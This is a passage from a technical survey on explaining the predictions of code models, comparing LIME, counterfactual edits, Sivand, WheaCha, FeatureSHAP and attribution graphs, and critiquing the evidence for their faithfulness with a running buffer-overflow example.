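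Shin and colleagues conclude that LIME and BreakDown are unstable and unreliable, but their experiment isn't a fair test of stability because every comparison changes the model being explained. Faithful explanations of two different models may have to differ, as with the attention maps of CodeBERT and CodeT5. A fair test would keep the model and the file fixed and repeat LIME with new random variants. This would also show how much of the disagreement in the table is noise.

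The experiment tests whether a developer can read such an explanation as a statement about the file. If two reasonable models flag a file for largely different reasons, neither list of metrics reliably describes what is wrong with it. A manager who restructured a file because of one list might have received quite different advice after a routine retraining of the model.

Shin and colleagues also took 90 correctly flagged files, explained each with both LIME and BreakDown, and compared the explanations with the bug reports and repairs. None of the explanations matched the cause of the bug. The bugs in `ActiveMQConnection.java` came from a misused variable and an incorrect condition, but one explanation for the file pointed to a high number of past changes.

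As they acknowledge, this result was to be expected, since all the metrics were high-level statistics. Even a faithful explanation based on those metrics could not have identified an incorrect condition. The choice of features is therefore at least as responsible for the failure as LIME is. Explanations built from tokens or lines can point to the defective code, although Line-DP's results show that they often don't.

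### Sampling noise

LIME can give different explanations for the same model and input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the random sampling around the input as one source of this variation.

In the three-part example, the length check's coefficient can depend heavily on which variants LIME samples. If LIME samples only the complete function and the three versions with one part missing, the best linear fit gives the length check a coefficient of −0.4. If it instead samples only the version with all three parts missing and the three versions with one part present, the coefficient is zero. Both surrogates fit their four variants perfectly ($R^2 = 1$), but the length check is the most important part according to the first and irrelevant according to the second.

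Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the effect on real text classifiers. They compared LIME's explanations at the default of 5,000 variants with those from other sample sizes between 1,000 and 7,000. The average similarity was 82% to 84% on two sets of texts, but only 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. They attribute the difference to the reviews' length, because a surrogate for a longer text needs more examples.

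Larger samples made LIME's explanations more stable, with diminishing returns. On the film reviews, small differences in sample size changed the explanations considerably when there were fewer than about 4,000 variants. Burger and colleagues therefore criticise earlier research that used only 500 variants and so overestimated LIME's instability. They didn't determine what causes the remaining instability.

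They also searched for harmless edits that would change an explanation but not the prediction. In a patient's description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh place in the explanation's ranking, while the classifier's diagnosis stayed the same. An algorithm looked for the most damaging edits, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often ordinary rewording causes it.

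All these experiments used English text, and code may need a different number of variants. For a short function, a tool can avoid sampling noise by running every variant. Dividing `greet` into eight lines, for example, gives only 256. Someone must still choose the width, and the variants may not be reasonable inputs.

### Deleted code and fluent replacements

Randomly deleting tokens produces text that nobody would write. In English, "the movie was bad" might become "movie bad". The effect on code is more severe, because deleting one bracket from `greet` prevents it from compiling, and deleting line 3 leaves `buf` undeclared. When LIME treats a text as a collection of words, deleting a word removes every occurrence, so `name` would vanish from lines 1, 4, 6 and 7.

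Some deletions compile but change the program in unexpected ways. Deleting only line 4 of `greet`, which is half of an inadequate length check, makes the `return` on line 5 unconditional. The function then always returns before it reaches `strcpy`, so the overflow cannot happen. If a detector correctly lowered its score for this variant, line 4 would look like a cause of danger for the wrong reason. The three-part example therefore removes lines 4 and 5 together.

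Such variants fail the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues unless the detector was trained on similar code. This problem matters a great deal for Transformers, but less for models like the one behind Line-DP, which only count tokens and don't process syntax. Even a neutral placeholder doesn't fully solve it, because Lopardo and colleagues showed algebraically that LIME's scores depend on what the placeholder contributes.

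*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces words instead of deleting them. It chooses which words to keep and uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, to fill the gaps with natural wording. Half of the 20 variants are meant to preserve the original label, and the other half to change it. Each combination of kept words produces exactly one variant, in which those words must stay unchanged. In an earlier method, LLiMe, a language model instead paraphrases the whole text freely and so changes many things at once.

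The study explained BERT's predictions for 150 short texts by scoring each word, then compared the scores with the words that people had marked as important. The table shows ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
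| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM comes first on all three tasks, but LIME's score of 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences is strangely low. Mihaila and colleagues argue that broken variants provide no signal, but an explanation without signal would score about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, which is higher than LIME-LLM's score. LIME's scores evidently contained information, and a reversed sign somewhere in the experiment may explain the result. The large improvements over LIME on the second and third tasks therefore deserve caution.

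The experiment also measures plausibility, although the paper describes the results as "fidelity". LIME-LLM masks words that are likely to be important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model that fills the gaps encodes which words express sentiment. Agreement with people could therefore come partly from the method rather than from BERT. The word substitution method that Kou and colleagues recommended for code generation has a similar weakness.

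These experiments have not yet shown that fluent replacements work for code. A language model might replace the copy on line 6 with `strncpy(buf, name, sizeof(buf) - 1)`, which looks natural. But the score could then fall either because `strcpy` is gone or because the detector gives the safer call a lower score, so the coefficient for line 6 would depend on the replacement.

Code has one advantage over English, because a compiler can reject broken variants automatically. But with those variants rejected, the declaration of `buf` could never be removed without the lines that use it, so the surrogate would have less information for separating their effects.

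### Cheap models as stand-ins

Running thousands of variants is affordable with CodeBERT but expensive with a large commercial model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining 50 examples with 1,000 variants each would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. They propose running the variants through a small, cheap model instead and using the resulting surrogate to explain the large one.

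This makes sense only if the two models behave alike near the input, so Liu and colleagues added two checks. For each type of task, they compare the cheap explanation with a direct one on up to 50 examples. Fidelity here is the share of variants for which a surrogate correctly predicts the large model's answer. If $q_{\text{proxy}}$ is the fidelity of the cheap explanation and $q_{\text{direct}}$ that of the direct one, they compute

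$$d=q_{\text{proxy}}-0.9\,q_{\text{direct}}$$

for each example and accept the cheap model if a statistical test shows that the average of $d$ is above zero. For each new input, they then check that both models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they pay for a direct explanation.

The study tested twelve language models on judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and giving short factual answers. Of the cheap models that passed the check on a task, 98.9% were faithful enough by this standard. The average saving for GPT-4o was 90.5%, but on multiple-choice questions the best of the paid stand-ins for LIME saved about 79%.

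| Task | LIME on GPT-4o itself | LIME on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Short factual answers | 97.7% | 89.4% |

The figures show how often each surrogate predicted GPT-4o's answers on the variants, but they need to be compared with the accuracy of a trivial surrogate. In the three-part example, the detector flags only two of the eight variants at a threshold of 0.5, so a surrogate that always answers "not flagged" would be right 75% of the time without explaining anything. Similarly, if most variants of a film review keep their original label, a surrogate that always predicts that label would have high accuracy.

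Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful for shortening prompts. They removed the worked examples that were least important according to the explanations, while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. Explanations from the cheap models allowed 91.3% as much shortening as direct explanations, and more than random deletion. This is better evidence than the accuracy figures because it depends on how GPT-4o behaved after the edits.

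None of the tasks involved program code. The checks would also be insufficient for a developer who wants to understand one warning. The statistical test concerns the average over many inputs, and the check on the individual input requires only that the two models give the same answer. Two detectors that flag `greet` for different reasons would pass the individual check, but the surrogate detector's explanation would be wrong about the original.

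The developer can close much of this gap by testing the surrogate's explanation on the original model. If the surrogate gives the highest scores to `strcpy` and the length check, the developer can remove each one separately and then both together, which takes three extra runs. For the invented detector, these runs would show that the length check matters twice as much as the surrogate predicted, and only when `strcpy` is present. The full set of 5,000 variants helps find lines worth testing, but a few runs on the original model are enough to catch a mistake about those lines.

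## What can a developer check by editing or shrinking the code?

A developer can test a surrogate-based claim about a line with a few runs of the original model, but someone has to choose the inputs. Some methods do this automatically by searching for a small edit that changes the model's prediction or a small piece of the code that preserves it. The developer can then run the model on the resulting short program to confirm the explanation.

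### The smallest edit that changes the prediction

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) explains the predictions of models that review code changes at Facebook. One of these models predicts whether a change will slow a program down. In the paper's example, the model predicts a slowdown, and the explanation is that it would no longer predict one if the code called `genSimple` instead of `genHandle`. A developer can then investigate the `genHandle` call first.

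The search works as follows:

1. Hide a token and let a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps, suggest likely replacements. If the token is an identifier, replace it everywhere.
2. Run the explained model on each edited version and keep the edits that change its prediction.
3. If no replacement of one token works, extend the most promising candidate by another token and try again.
4. Show the developer up to five of the successful edits, starting with those that lower the predicted probability most.

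The masked model keeps the edited code natural, which avoids many of the broken variants that LIME produces. Every edit has also passed a test on the explained model, so the developer doesn't have to trust a fitted approximation. *iFlip* (2026) extends this kind of search by giving the generator feedback when an edit fails to change the prediction and having it try again.

Cito and colleagues also require the edit to change the *correct* answer. In an adversarial example, by contrast, the model's prediction changes but the correct answer doesn't. Their algorithm can't check whether the correct answer has changed. They argue that a model that is accurate on natural code will usually be right about both versions, so when its prediction changes, the correct answer has usually changed too. This argument assumes that the model is accurate, which a developer may want to question.

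A good detector might stop flagging `greet` when a developer changes 64 to 31. The detector that relies on the logging call might stop flagging it when the developer changes `log_info` to `printf`. The second edit shows that the detector follows a bad rule, but it doesn't meet the requirement that the correct answer change, because the overflow is still there.

### Thirty code changes at Facebook

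Three engineers and researchers at Facebook judged explanations for 30 predictions, 20 about performance and 10 about whether the test plan for a change should include a screenshot. They found 25 of the explanations useful, including 9 very useful ones. They also judged whether each prediction was correct or a false alarm, and were right in 26 cases.

These numbers are encouraging, but they don't measure how much the edits helped, because nobody judged the same predictions without explanations. If three-quarters of the warnings were real, for example, a person who believed all of them would be right 75% of the time. The 30 judgements also came from only three people. Even if the judgements were independent, 26 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

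The participants mainly identified false alarms by explanations that made no sense, such as an edit to an irrelevant part of the code. Cito and colleagues defend this reasoning because if an edit changes the prediction but not the correct answer, the model must be wrong about one of the two versions. They take this as a strong hint that it is wrong about the original.

However, the model may instead be wrong about the edited version, as the detector is when `log_info` becomes `printf` in `greet`. Its warning about the original code is correct, so a developer who dismissed it because the edit seemed absurd would leave a real overflow in the program.

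In a separate comparison, the researchers took 30 changes that experts had examined for unsafe flows of data. They found edits of at most five tokens for only 11 of them. For 10 of the 11, at least one of the top five edits matched the expert's reason, meaning at least half of the tokens overlapped. Two of the researchers made these judgements.

A method that deletes tokens instead of replacing them won or tied in 2 of the 11 cases, compared with 10 for replacement. But replacement had an advantage, because all 11 were cases in which it had found an edit. One change had 124 successful edits, each of two or three tokens, so a short edit is often one of many possible explanations.

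### Did the edit matter, or only its length?

A developer's repair is a natural counterfactual edit, after which the predicted probability of a vulnerability should fall. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating fix reversal* on 564 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. All four detectors, including one based on CodeBERT, gave the repaired version the higher probability in more than half of the pairs. When the repair made the function more than 15% longer, the CodeBERT detector ranked only 25.8% of those pairs correctly.

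Function length explains much of this. In the training data, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth, so a detector can score well by flagging longer functions. Repairs usually add code, which would make such a detector more likely to flag the repaired function.

The researchers selected 133 pairs in which the repair had lengthened the function. The four detectors ranked only 12% to 28% of these pairs correctly. The researchers then added unrelated comments, which don't change a program's behaviour, to the vulnerable versions until they were longer than the repaired ones. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose to between 59% and 91%.

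An edit test needs a control because deleting code also shortens it. If deleting the logging call from `greet` lowers the predicted probability from 0.94 to 0.20, the developer should also try replacing the call with a comment of the same length. If the probability then stays near 0.94, the detector was probably responding mainly to the code's length rather than to the call.

An edit that doesn't change a detector's output can also mislead. Many detectors read only the first 510 tokens, so edits beyond that point cannot change their output, however serious the flaw. In PrimeVul's vulnerable training functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the repairs lay entirely beyond the first 510.

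Bian and colleagues trained a detector to depend less on length. It ranked 59.4% of the 564 pairs correctly, which is more than competing detectors did but not much more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Deleting code while the prediction holds

Sivand, from *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021), shrinks code while keeping the model's prediction the same. It adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. Sivand splits the code into parts and checks whether any part alone gets the original prediction. If none does, it tries leaving out one part at a time. When a smaller version keeps the prediction, Sivand continues with that version. Otherwise, it splits the code more finely. It stops when deleting any single token would change the prediction.

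Suppose Sivand shrinks `greet` for the detector that relies on the logging call. Sivand first tries lines 1 to 4, which the detector doesn't flag, and then lines 5 to 8, which the detector does flag. It splits lines 5 to 8 again, keeps lines 7 and 8, and eventually reaches little more than `log_info`.

The model code2vec correctly predicted the name of a Java method, `onCreate`, which sets up a screen in an Android app. Sivand reduced the method's body to `s.onCreate();`, and the model still gave the correct name a probability of 0.79. The name's appearance in the body was evidently enough for the prediction, without any sign that the method belonged to an Android app.

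Sivand removed 61% to 62% of the removable tokens without changing the prediction for two models that name methods, and 89% to 94% for two that find misused variables. It removed about as much when the prediction was wrong as when it was correct (64.8% against 62.9% on average), so a developer can't tell whether a prediction is right from how little code is left.

Rabin and colleagues also compared the remaining tokens with an equal number of tokens chosen by attention. The overlap was 64% and 73% for the two method-naming models, and 86% for the Transformer that finds misused variables. For the method-naming models, so many tokens remained that a random selection would have overlapped with them by roughly 40%. For the Transformer, Sivand could not delete any variable, so the high overlap may mostly show that attention goes to variables.

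### Why a sufficient fragment may not be the reason

Each of Sivand's fragments is sufficient on its own for the model to make the same prediction, but the model may not have needed that fragment when it had the whole program.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, show this with a Java method that a graph neural network, seq-GNN, correctly names `addItem`. The network can predict `addItem` from the method's last line alone, which logs the text "Add item;", but deleting that line leaves the prediction almost unchanged. They report that removing Sivand's fragments hardly ever changed a prediction in their large-scale tests.

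They call the decisive part of a program "wheat" and the rest "chaff". For a model $M$ and a program $P$, the decisive fragment $W$ is a part of $P$ that satisfies

$$M(W)=M(P)\quad\text{and}\quad M(P\setminus W)\neq M(P)$$

where $P\setminus W$ is the program without the fragment. The first condition makes $W$ sufficient and the second makes it necessary. The fragment must also be minimal, which means that no shorter part of the program meets both conditions. Without that requirement, the entire body of a function would usually qualify as its own explanation.

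Three simple detectors for `greet` show what the definition adds and what it leaves out:

| The detector flags code that contains | Flags `strcpy` alone? | Flags `greet` without `strcpy`? | Sivand's fragment | Decisive fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | Yes | No | `strcpy` | `strcpy` |
| `strcpy` or `log_info` | Yes | Yes | Either call | Both calls |
| `strcpy` and `log_info` | No | No | Both calls | Both calls |

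For the "or" detector, Sivand finds only one of the two calls. WheaCha finds both, but it also finds both for the "and" detector. A developer needs the two extra runs in the middle columns to tell whether either call is enough or both are required.

How well the definition works also depends on the kind of prediction. Wang and colleagues prove that every prediction has a decisive fragment, but their proof assumes that removing the whole body changes the prediction. A detector that labels an empty function as safe breaks this assumption, so some of its "safe" labels may have no decisive fragment. For a model that chooses among many thousands of method names, necessity is too easy to satisfy, since a change in the prediction from `addItem` to `addNewItem` would count.

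When a model predicts probabilities, sufficiency and necessity can be matters of degree. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if the average output stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original when the other features vary. The set is necessary if varying the set itself brings the average output within $\epsilon$ of the baseline, the average when all features vary. A fall in probability from 0.94 to 0.49 crosses a threshold of 0.5 and would satisfy WheaCha's necessity condition, but it would not satisfy this stricter definition if the baseline were 0.05 and the tolerance small.

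Tests of sufficiency and necessity also give different results in much larger models. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models on recommending financial advisers and rating risky prompts. Each model named the three factors that had influenced its answer most. The researchers then altered each factor alone, or kept it while removing the others, and ran every altered input three times.

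The rankings of the named factors by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35 for advisers and at 0.38 to 0.87 for prompts. The models' own rankings of the adviser factors agreed weakly with both (about 0.35 on average). In 58% of those answers, a factor the model hadn't named was more necessary than at least one it had named. Some such cases are to be expected, since there were 15 unnamed factors. Neither task involved code.

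### Reduce and mutate

WheaCha can't rely on delta debugging, because adding code to a fragment may change a code model's prediction. In the `addItem` example, the fragment `mItems.add();` is enough to produce the original prediction, but some longer fragments that contain it are not. Delta debugging therefore stopped at a fragment that still contained a call to `size`, a `return` and an unnecessary argument.

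WheaCha searches in two stages. The "reduce" stage tests each statement alone, then every pair, and so on, until it finds a combination that is both sufficient and necessary. The "mutate" stage then tries to delete each part of that combination. If a deletion fails, it tries replacing the part with a word absent from the model's training data, which shows whether the specific name matters or only the structure around it.

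The `addItem` method gets a list called `mItems`, checks a position against the list's size, inserts a new item, sends a notification and writes the log message. The table shows the main steps of the search.

| Fragment | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();` | No | Not needed | Try other statements |
| `log("Add item;");` | Yes | No | Try other statements |
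| `mItems.add(position, genItem());` | Yes | Yes | Begin mutating |
| The same call without `mItems`, or with an unknown name in its place | No | Not needed | Restore `mItems` |
| `mItems.add(genItem());` | Yes | Yes | Keep the deletion |
| `mItems.add();` | Yes | Yes | Stop, since `add` must stay too |

Without `mItems.add();`, the network names the method `retQueue`, after the call that gets the list. A developer can repeat both decisive tests in two runs. The result also makes sense to a programmer, since the method adds to a list of items.

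The second test uses rather odd code, though. When WheaCha removes `mItems.add();` from the full method, the call's two arguments remain as separate statements. The prediction could change because the call is gone or because the leftover code is strange.

### Small fragments, often a single name

Wang and colleagues applied the technique to CodeBERT and three older models, whose tasks were naming methods, finding misused variables and describing functions. Decisive fragments averaged 5.7 to 9.9 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. The search took less than 20 seconds on average. For 79,208 methods, they also tested every shorter combination of tokens and never found a smaller decisive fragment. This check took almost three months.

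In 49% to 78% of cases, with CodeBERT at 49%, every statement in the fragment was just an identifier. One model named a sorting method correctly because of the variable `swapped`, which many sorting programs use to record whether they have exchanged two values. The fragment did not include the loops and comparisons that do the sorting.

These fragments look nothing like the complete functions in the training data, so the models' predictions for them might be meaningless. To test this, the researchers generated fragment-like programs from the training data and asked 458 students and 84 professional developers whether the original label suited each one. A program kept its label if two people agreed that it was suitable, and otherwise got a new one. The researchers then added a balanced selection of these programs to the training data, retrained the models and searched for the fragments again.

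| Fragment after retraining | WheaCha | Sivand |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 92.5–97.3% | 37.8–46.2% |
| Different, but from the same piece of code | 1.7–4.3% | 23.9–36.7% |
| Entirely different | 0.8–3.9% | 21.4–35.2% |

The high agreement is good evidence that WheaCha's fragments do not depend on how a model happens to handle unfamiliar input. The comparison with Sivand is less fair. The added programs came from WheaCha's own search, so they prepared the models better for WheaCha's fragments than for Sivand's. A program can also contain many sufficient fragments, and Sivand stops at whichever one its search reaches. A slight change in the model can lead its search to a different one, even if both fragments are sufficient before and after retraining.

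### Does attention find the decisive fragment?

Wang and colleagues then ranked the tokens of each program by attention, integrated gradients and SHAP. The table shows how often the highest-ranked tokens included the *whole* decisive fragment.

| Model | Method | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 70% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Attention | 52.5% | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
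| | Integrated gradients | 8.2% | 11.4% | 13.9% | 21.7% | 27.9% |
| | SHAP | 4.4% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 55.2% |
| seq-GNN | Attention | 41.4% | 45.8% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 60.1% |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.7% | 6.3% | 10.2% | 17.9% | 25.5% |
| | SHAP | 6.1% | 9.3% | 12.0% | 38.2% | 60.6% |
| GGNN | Attention | 38.2% | 42.3% | 52.5% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| | Integrated gradients | 2.0% | 4.6% | 9.2% | 15.7% | 23.2% |
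| | SHAP | 4.7% | 7.6% | 11.7% | 21.5% | 65.2% |
| CodeBERT | Attention | 42.0% | 48.4% | 52.0% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| | Integrated gradients | 6.2% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 29.5% |
| | SHAP | 6.2% | 11.5% | 15.7% | 27.3% | 73.6% |

In 42% of programs, a developer who looks at the brightest tenth of the tokens in the attention map would find everything that decided CodeBERT's prediction, compared with about 6% for the other two methods. This is the best result for attention maps among the experiments on individual programs. The advantage may be even larger, because a fragment of seven tokens fits into the top tenth only if the function has at least 70 tokens.

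The right-hand side of the table is much less favourable. Even the top 90% of tokens by attention miss part of CodeBERT's decisive fragment in 37% of programs, so at least one decisive token is in the lowest tenth. Attention tends either to succeed completely or to leave something essential almost uncoloured, and a developer can't tell which from the map. SHAP overtakes attention at the 90% level for three of the four models, but a map that colours that much of a function is useless.

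The results for integrated gradients are suspiciously bad. A random selection of 90% of the tokens would include the whole of a seven-token fragment almost half the time, but integrated gradients included it in only 23% to 30% of programs. This may be because the method started from an all-zero input. Cito and colleagues also tried the method on their models and got no useful explanations, and they point out that no meaningful token lies halfway between a blank and a keyword.

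Two details make the CodeBERT figures less certain. Wang and colleagues don't specify how they turned CodeBERT's 144 attention matrices into one ranking. They also say the comparison used only programs from the brute-force check, but they don't list CodeBERT or GGNN among the models used in that check.

The decisive fragment isn't a neutral standard for judging the other methods either, because SHAP could score every token correctly by its own definition and still rank part of the fragment low.

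### The model's reason and the program's flaw

For the detector that relies on the logging call, all three methods would probably identify `log_info`. The counterfactual edit would replace it, Sivand would remove almost everything else, and WheaCha would find it both sufficient and necessary for the warning. Each result would correctly explain why the detector gave the warning, but would not give a developer a reason to believe it.

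Finding the flaw in the fragment would not prove much by itself. If a detector relies on `strcpy` wherever it appears, `strcpy` will also be the decisive fragment in a function that checks the length correctly.

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) combine the two kinds of check in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They take vulnerable functions from a test set, shrink each one while the detector's prediction stays the same, and test whether the remaining code still contains the known vulnerability. A detector that needs only `log_info` to flag `greet` would fail this test. When a detector fails, their measure, "signal-aware recall", does not count the function as detected.

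This method is useful for comparing detectors, but it can be too harsh on a single prediction. The "or" detector would flag `greet` because of `strcpy` even without the logging call, yet it would get no credit if the deletions happened to leave `log_info` instead of `strcpy`. The method also requires knowing where the vulnerability is, which a developer with a new warning doesn't know.

WheaCha's fragments can also be used to find training programs that resemble the one being explained. In a study with 32 data scientists, Wang and colleagues compared this method with a search for training programs that were similar as a whole. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the fragment-based examples 4.5 for accuracy and the others 1.8. These ratings are weak evidence about faithfulness, because the researchers had told participants beforehand that the technique finds the programs from which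 the model learned.

Participants were less willing to use the models themselves, rating their comfort with using a model alongside these explanations at only 3.1. Some said that an accurate explanation doesn't help much if the model relies on almost random features of the text, because they still have to read the rest of the program to judge the prediction.

The 2023 version of WheaCha tests usefulness more directly. People had to identify defective models, such as ones that had learned from mislabelled data or picked up a misleading pattern. They were far more accurate with WheaCha's fragments than with Sivand, counterfactual edits, integrated gradients or SHAP.

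## What can a developer check when the model writes the code?

A vulnerability detector gives each function one label, so there is one prediction to explain, whereas a model that writes programs makes a new prediction for every token. The code-writing model processes the request, chooses a token, appends it, and processes the longer text to choose the next one. Researchers call such models decoder-only.

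A program of 100 tokens needs 100 explanations, one for each token, and each may point to the program's own earlier tokens as well as to the request. Companies that sell access to closed models don't release the attention weights, so their customers can't draw an attention map. But a developer can check a program by running it, which isn't possible with a label that a model predicts.

One task in EvalPlus, a benchmark of small Python problems, asks for a function `generate_integers(a, b)` that returns the even digits between two positive integers in ascending order. The task description contains three examples:

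| Call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `generate_integers(2, 8)` | [2, 4, 6, 8] |
| `generate_integers(8, 2)` | [2, 4, 6, 8] |
| `generate_integers(10, 14)` | [] |

The second example shows that `a` can be larger than `b`. The third shows that 10, 12 and 14 don't count, because they aren't single digits. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, got this task wrong. It began its loop with `range(a`, although `range(min` would have led to a correct program. Python's `range` counts upwards by default, so a loop from 8 to 2 never runs and the function returns an empty list.

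### Code rationales: which tokens were enough?

Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, look for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to produce the next one. They call this set a code rationale. For a generated token $w_t$, it is the smallest set $R$ of earlier tokens for which

$$\arg\max_w P(w\mid R)=w_t$$

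Trying every set of tokens would take too long, so the search starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of $w_t$. It stops when $w_t$ becomes the model's top prediction. The resulting set may not be the smallest possible. Like Sivand's fragments, it is enough to produce the prediction, but the model might make the same prediction without it.

To help meet the validity condition, Palacio and colleagues trained their model further on code with randomly omitted words. But the rationales then describe the retrained model, which may not rely on the same tokens as the original. The extra training also means the method can't be used on closed models.

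Their method then sorts the tokens into categories such as conditionals, operators, indentation and nouns, and combines the results across many programs. They applied it to codeparrot-small, which has 110 million parameters, with four kinds of prompt. Indentation and punctuation were among the most frequent categories in the rationales, ahead of conditionals, Boolean values and assertions. Palacio and colleagues suspect that the model relies on meaningless details.

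The frequencies are weak evidence for this, because indentation and punctuation are also much more common than assertions in Python code. Indentation also carries meaning in Python, where it determines which `if` an `else` belongs to. The model solves only 3.8% of the tasks in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, on its first attempt, so we may learn little from it about the models of 2026.

Palacio and colleagues also surveyed 37 researchers and developers. Before seeing the rationales, participants marked the tokens they thought had led to a prediction in five Python completions and five generated Java tests. The overlap between their tokens and the rationales, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number in either set, was 0.074 for completions and 0.306 for tests. For comparison, two lists of seven tokens with one in common would score 0.077.

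Even so, 84% of participants thought the method would help to interpret a model's output, and 81% thought it would help to infer cause and effect. These are opinions about its usefulness, since participants could not delete a token and run the model again during the survey. Participants also judged whether the code was correct before they saw the rationales, so the study can't show whether rationales help people find mistakes.

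### Which part of the request shaped the program?

Developers usually think about requirements rather than tokens, so FeatureSHAP, from *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), computes Shapley values for parts of the input larger than tokens. A language model divides an English request into clauses, and a parser divides code into the signature and the main statements.

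FeatureSHAP leaves out different combinations of these parts, has the model answer again each time, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. Using a few large parts instead of many tokens keeps the number of combinations manageable. Like LIME, it works on closed models, and it doesn't need a cheaper model as a stand-in.

To test the scoring method, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, into programming requests. They kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same. In those cases the inserted sentence should score near zero, and it did, averaging 0.010 to 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores.

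The test is easier than it looks because the researchers kept only unchanged outputs. A Shapley value averages several effects, and this selection had already set one of them, the effect on the complete request, to zero.

A harder version of the test inserts requirements from other tasks. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted requirements an average score of 0.009 to 0.035, depending on the model and task. GPT-5-mini, which guessed the importance of each part from the request and the output, gave them 0.014 to 0.031. FeatureSHAP did somewhat better in most comparisons. But a method that never runs the model being explained can nearly match it, so the test does little to separate faithful scores from plausible ones.

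The way FeatureSHAP compares programs is a bigger problem for a developer. It uses CodeBLEU, which measures similarity in wording, syntax and data flow. Suppose a model writes `range(min(a, b), ...)` only because of the second example in `generate_integers`. Without that example it writes `range(a, ...)`, and the two programs look almost the same. The example would get a low score even though the program's correctness depends on it. Comparing the programs' test results would catch the difference.

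Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people, almost half of them PhD students. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. But participants rated faithfulness by how much they agreed that the brightest parts were the most important ones, which measures plausibility. One participant worried about mistakenly accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.

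### Influence through earlier output

Suppose a model writes `low, high = min(a, b), max(a, b)` and then `for num in range(low, high + 1)`. The loop may depend on the second example in the request only through the line before it. A method that measures only the direct influence of the request on each line would miss this indirect dependence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address the problem with a method called CAGE. It applies an existing explanation method to each step, including the influence of earlier output. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each step sum to 1. With invented numbers, the result might be:

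| | From the second example | From "even digits" | From the `low, high` line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `low, high` line | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Loop | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Judged by direct influence, "even digits" matters three times as much to the loop as the second example does. But the `low, high` line passes on most of the example's influence. The example's total influence on the loop is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and that of "even digits" is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. With the direct influences in a matrix $A$, CAGE computes all the totals at once:

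$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Here $A^2$ contains the influence that passes through one intermediate step, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because output can influence only what comes later.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on repeating facts, solving mathematical word problems and answering questions in several steps, but not on code. They deleted the most important sentences from the prompt and measured how far the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat the direct version of the same method in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11% on facts and questions and 16% on mathematics. The 40% figure in their abstract comes from a different measure, which is how evenly an explanation covers the sentences needed to solve a problem.

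CAGE assumes that influence multiplies along a path, which may not hold in a Transformer. It also discards negative scores, which hides any instruction that works by preventing something. If a request forbids recursion, its main effect may be to make a recursive call less likely, and a graph of positive influences can't show that.

### Why did the wrong token win?

Tan and colleagues keep the signs and ask a narrower question. Their contrastive attribution explains the difference between the model's raw scores for a wrong token and a right one:

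$$\Delta\ell=\ell(\text{wrong})-\ell(\text{right})$$

A difference of 1 means that the model assigns the wrong token about 2.7 times the probability of the right one. AttnLRP, which traces scores backwards through the network, divides this difference among the input tokens. Input tokens with positive scores push the prediction towards the wrong token, and those with negative scores push it towards the right one.

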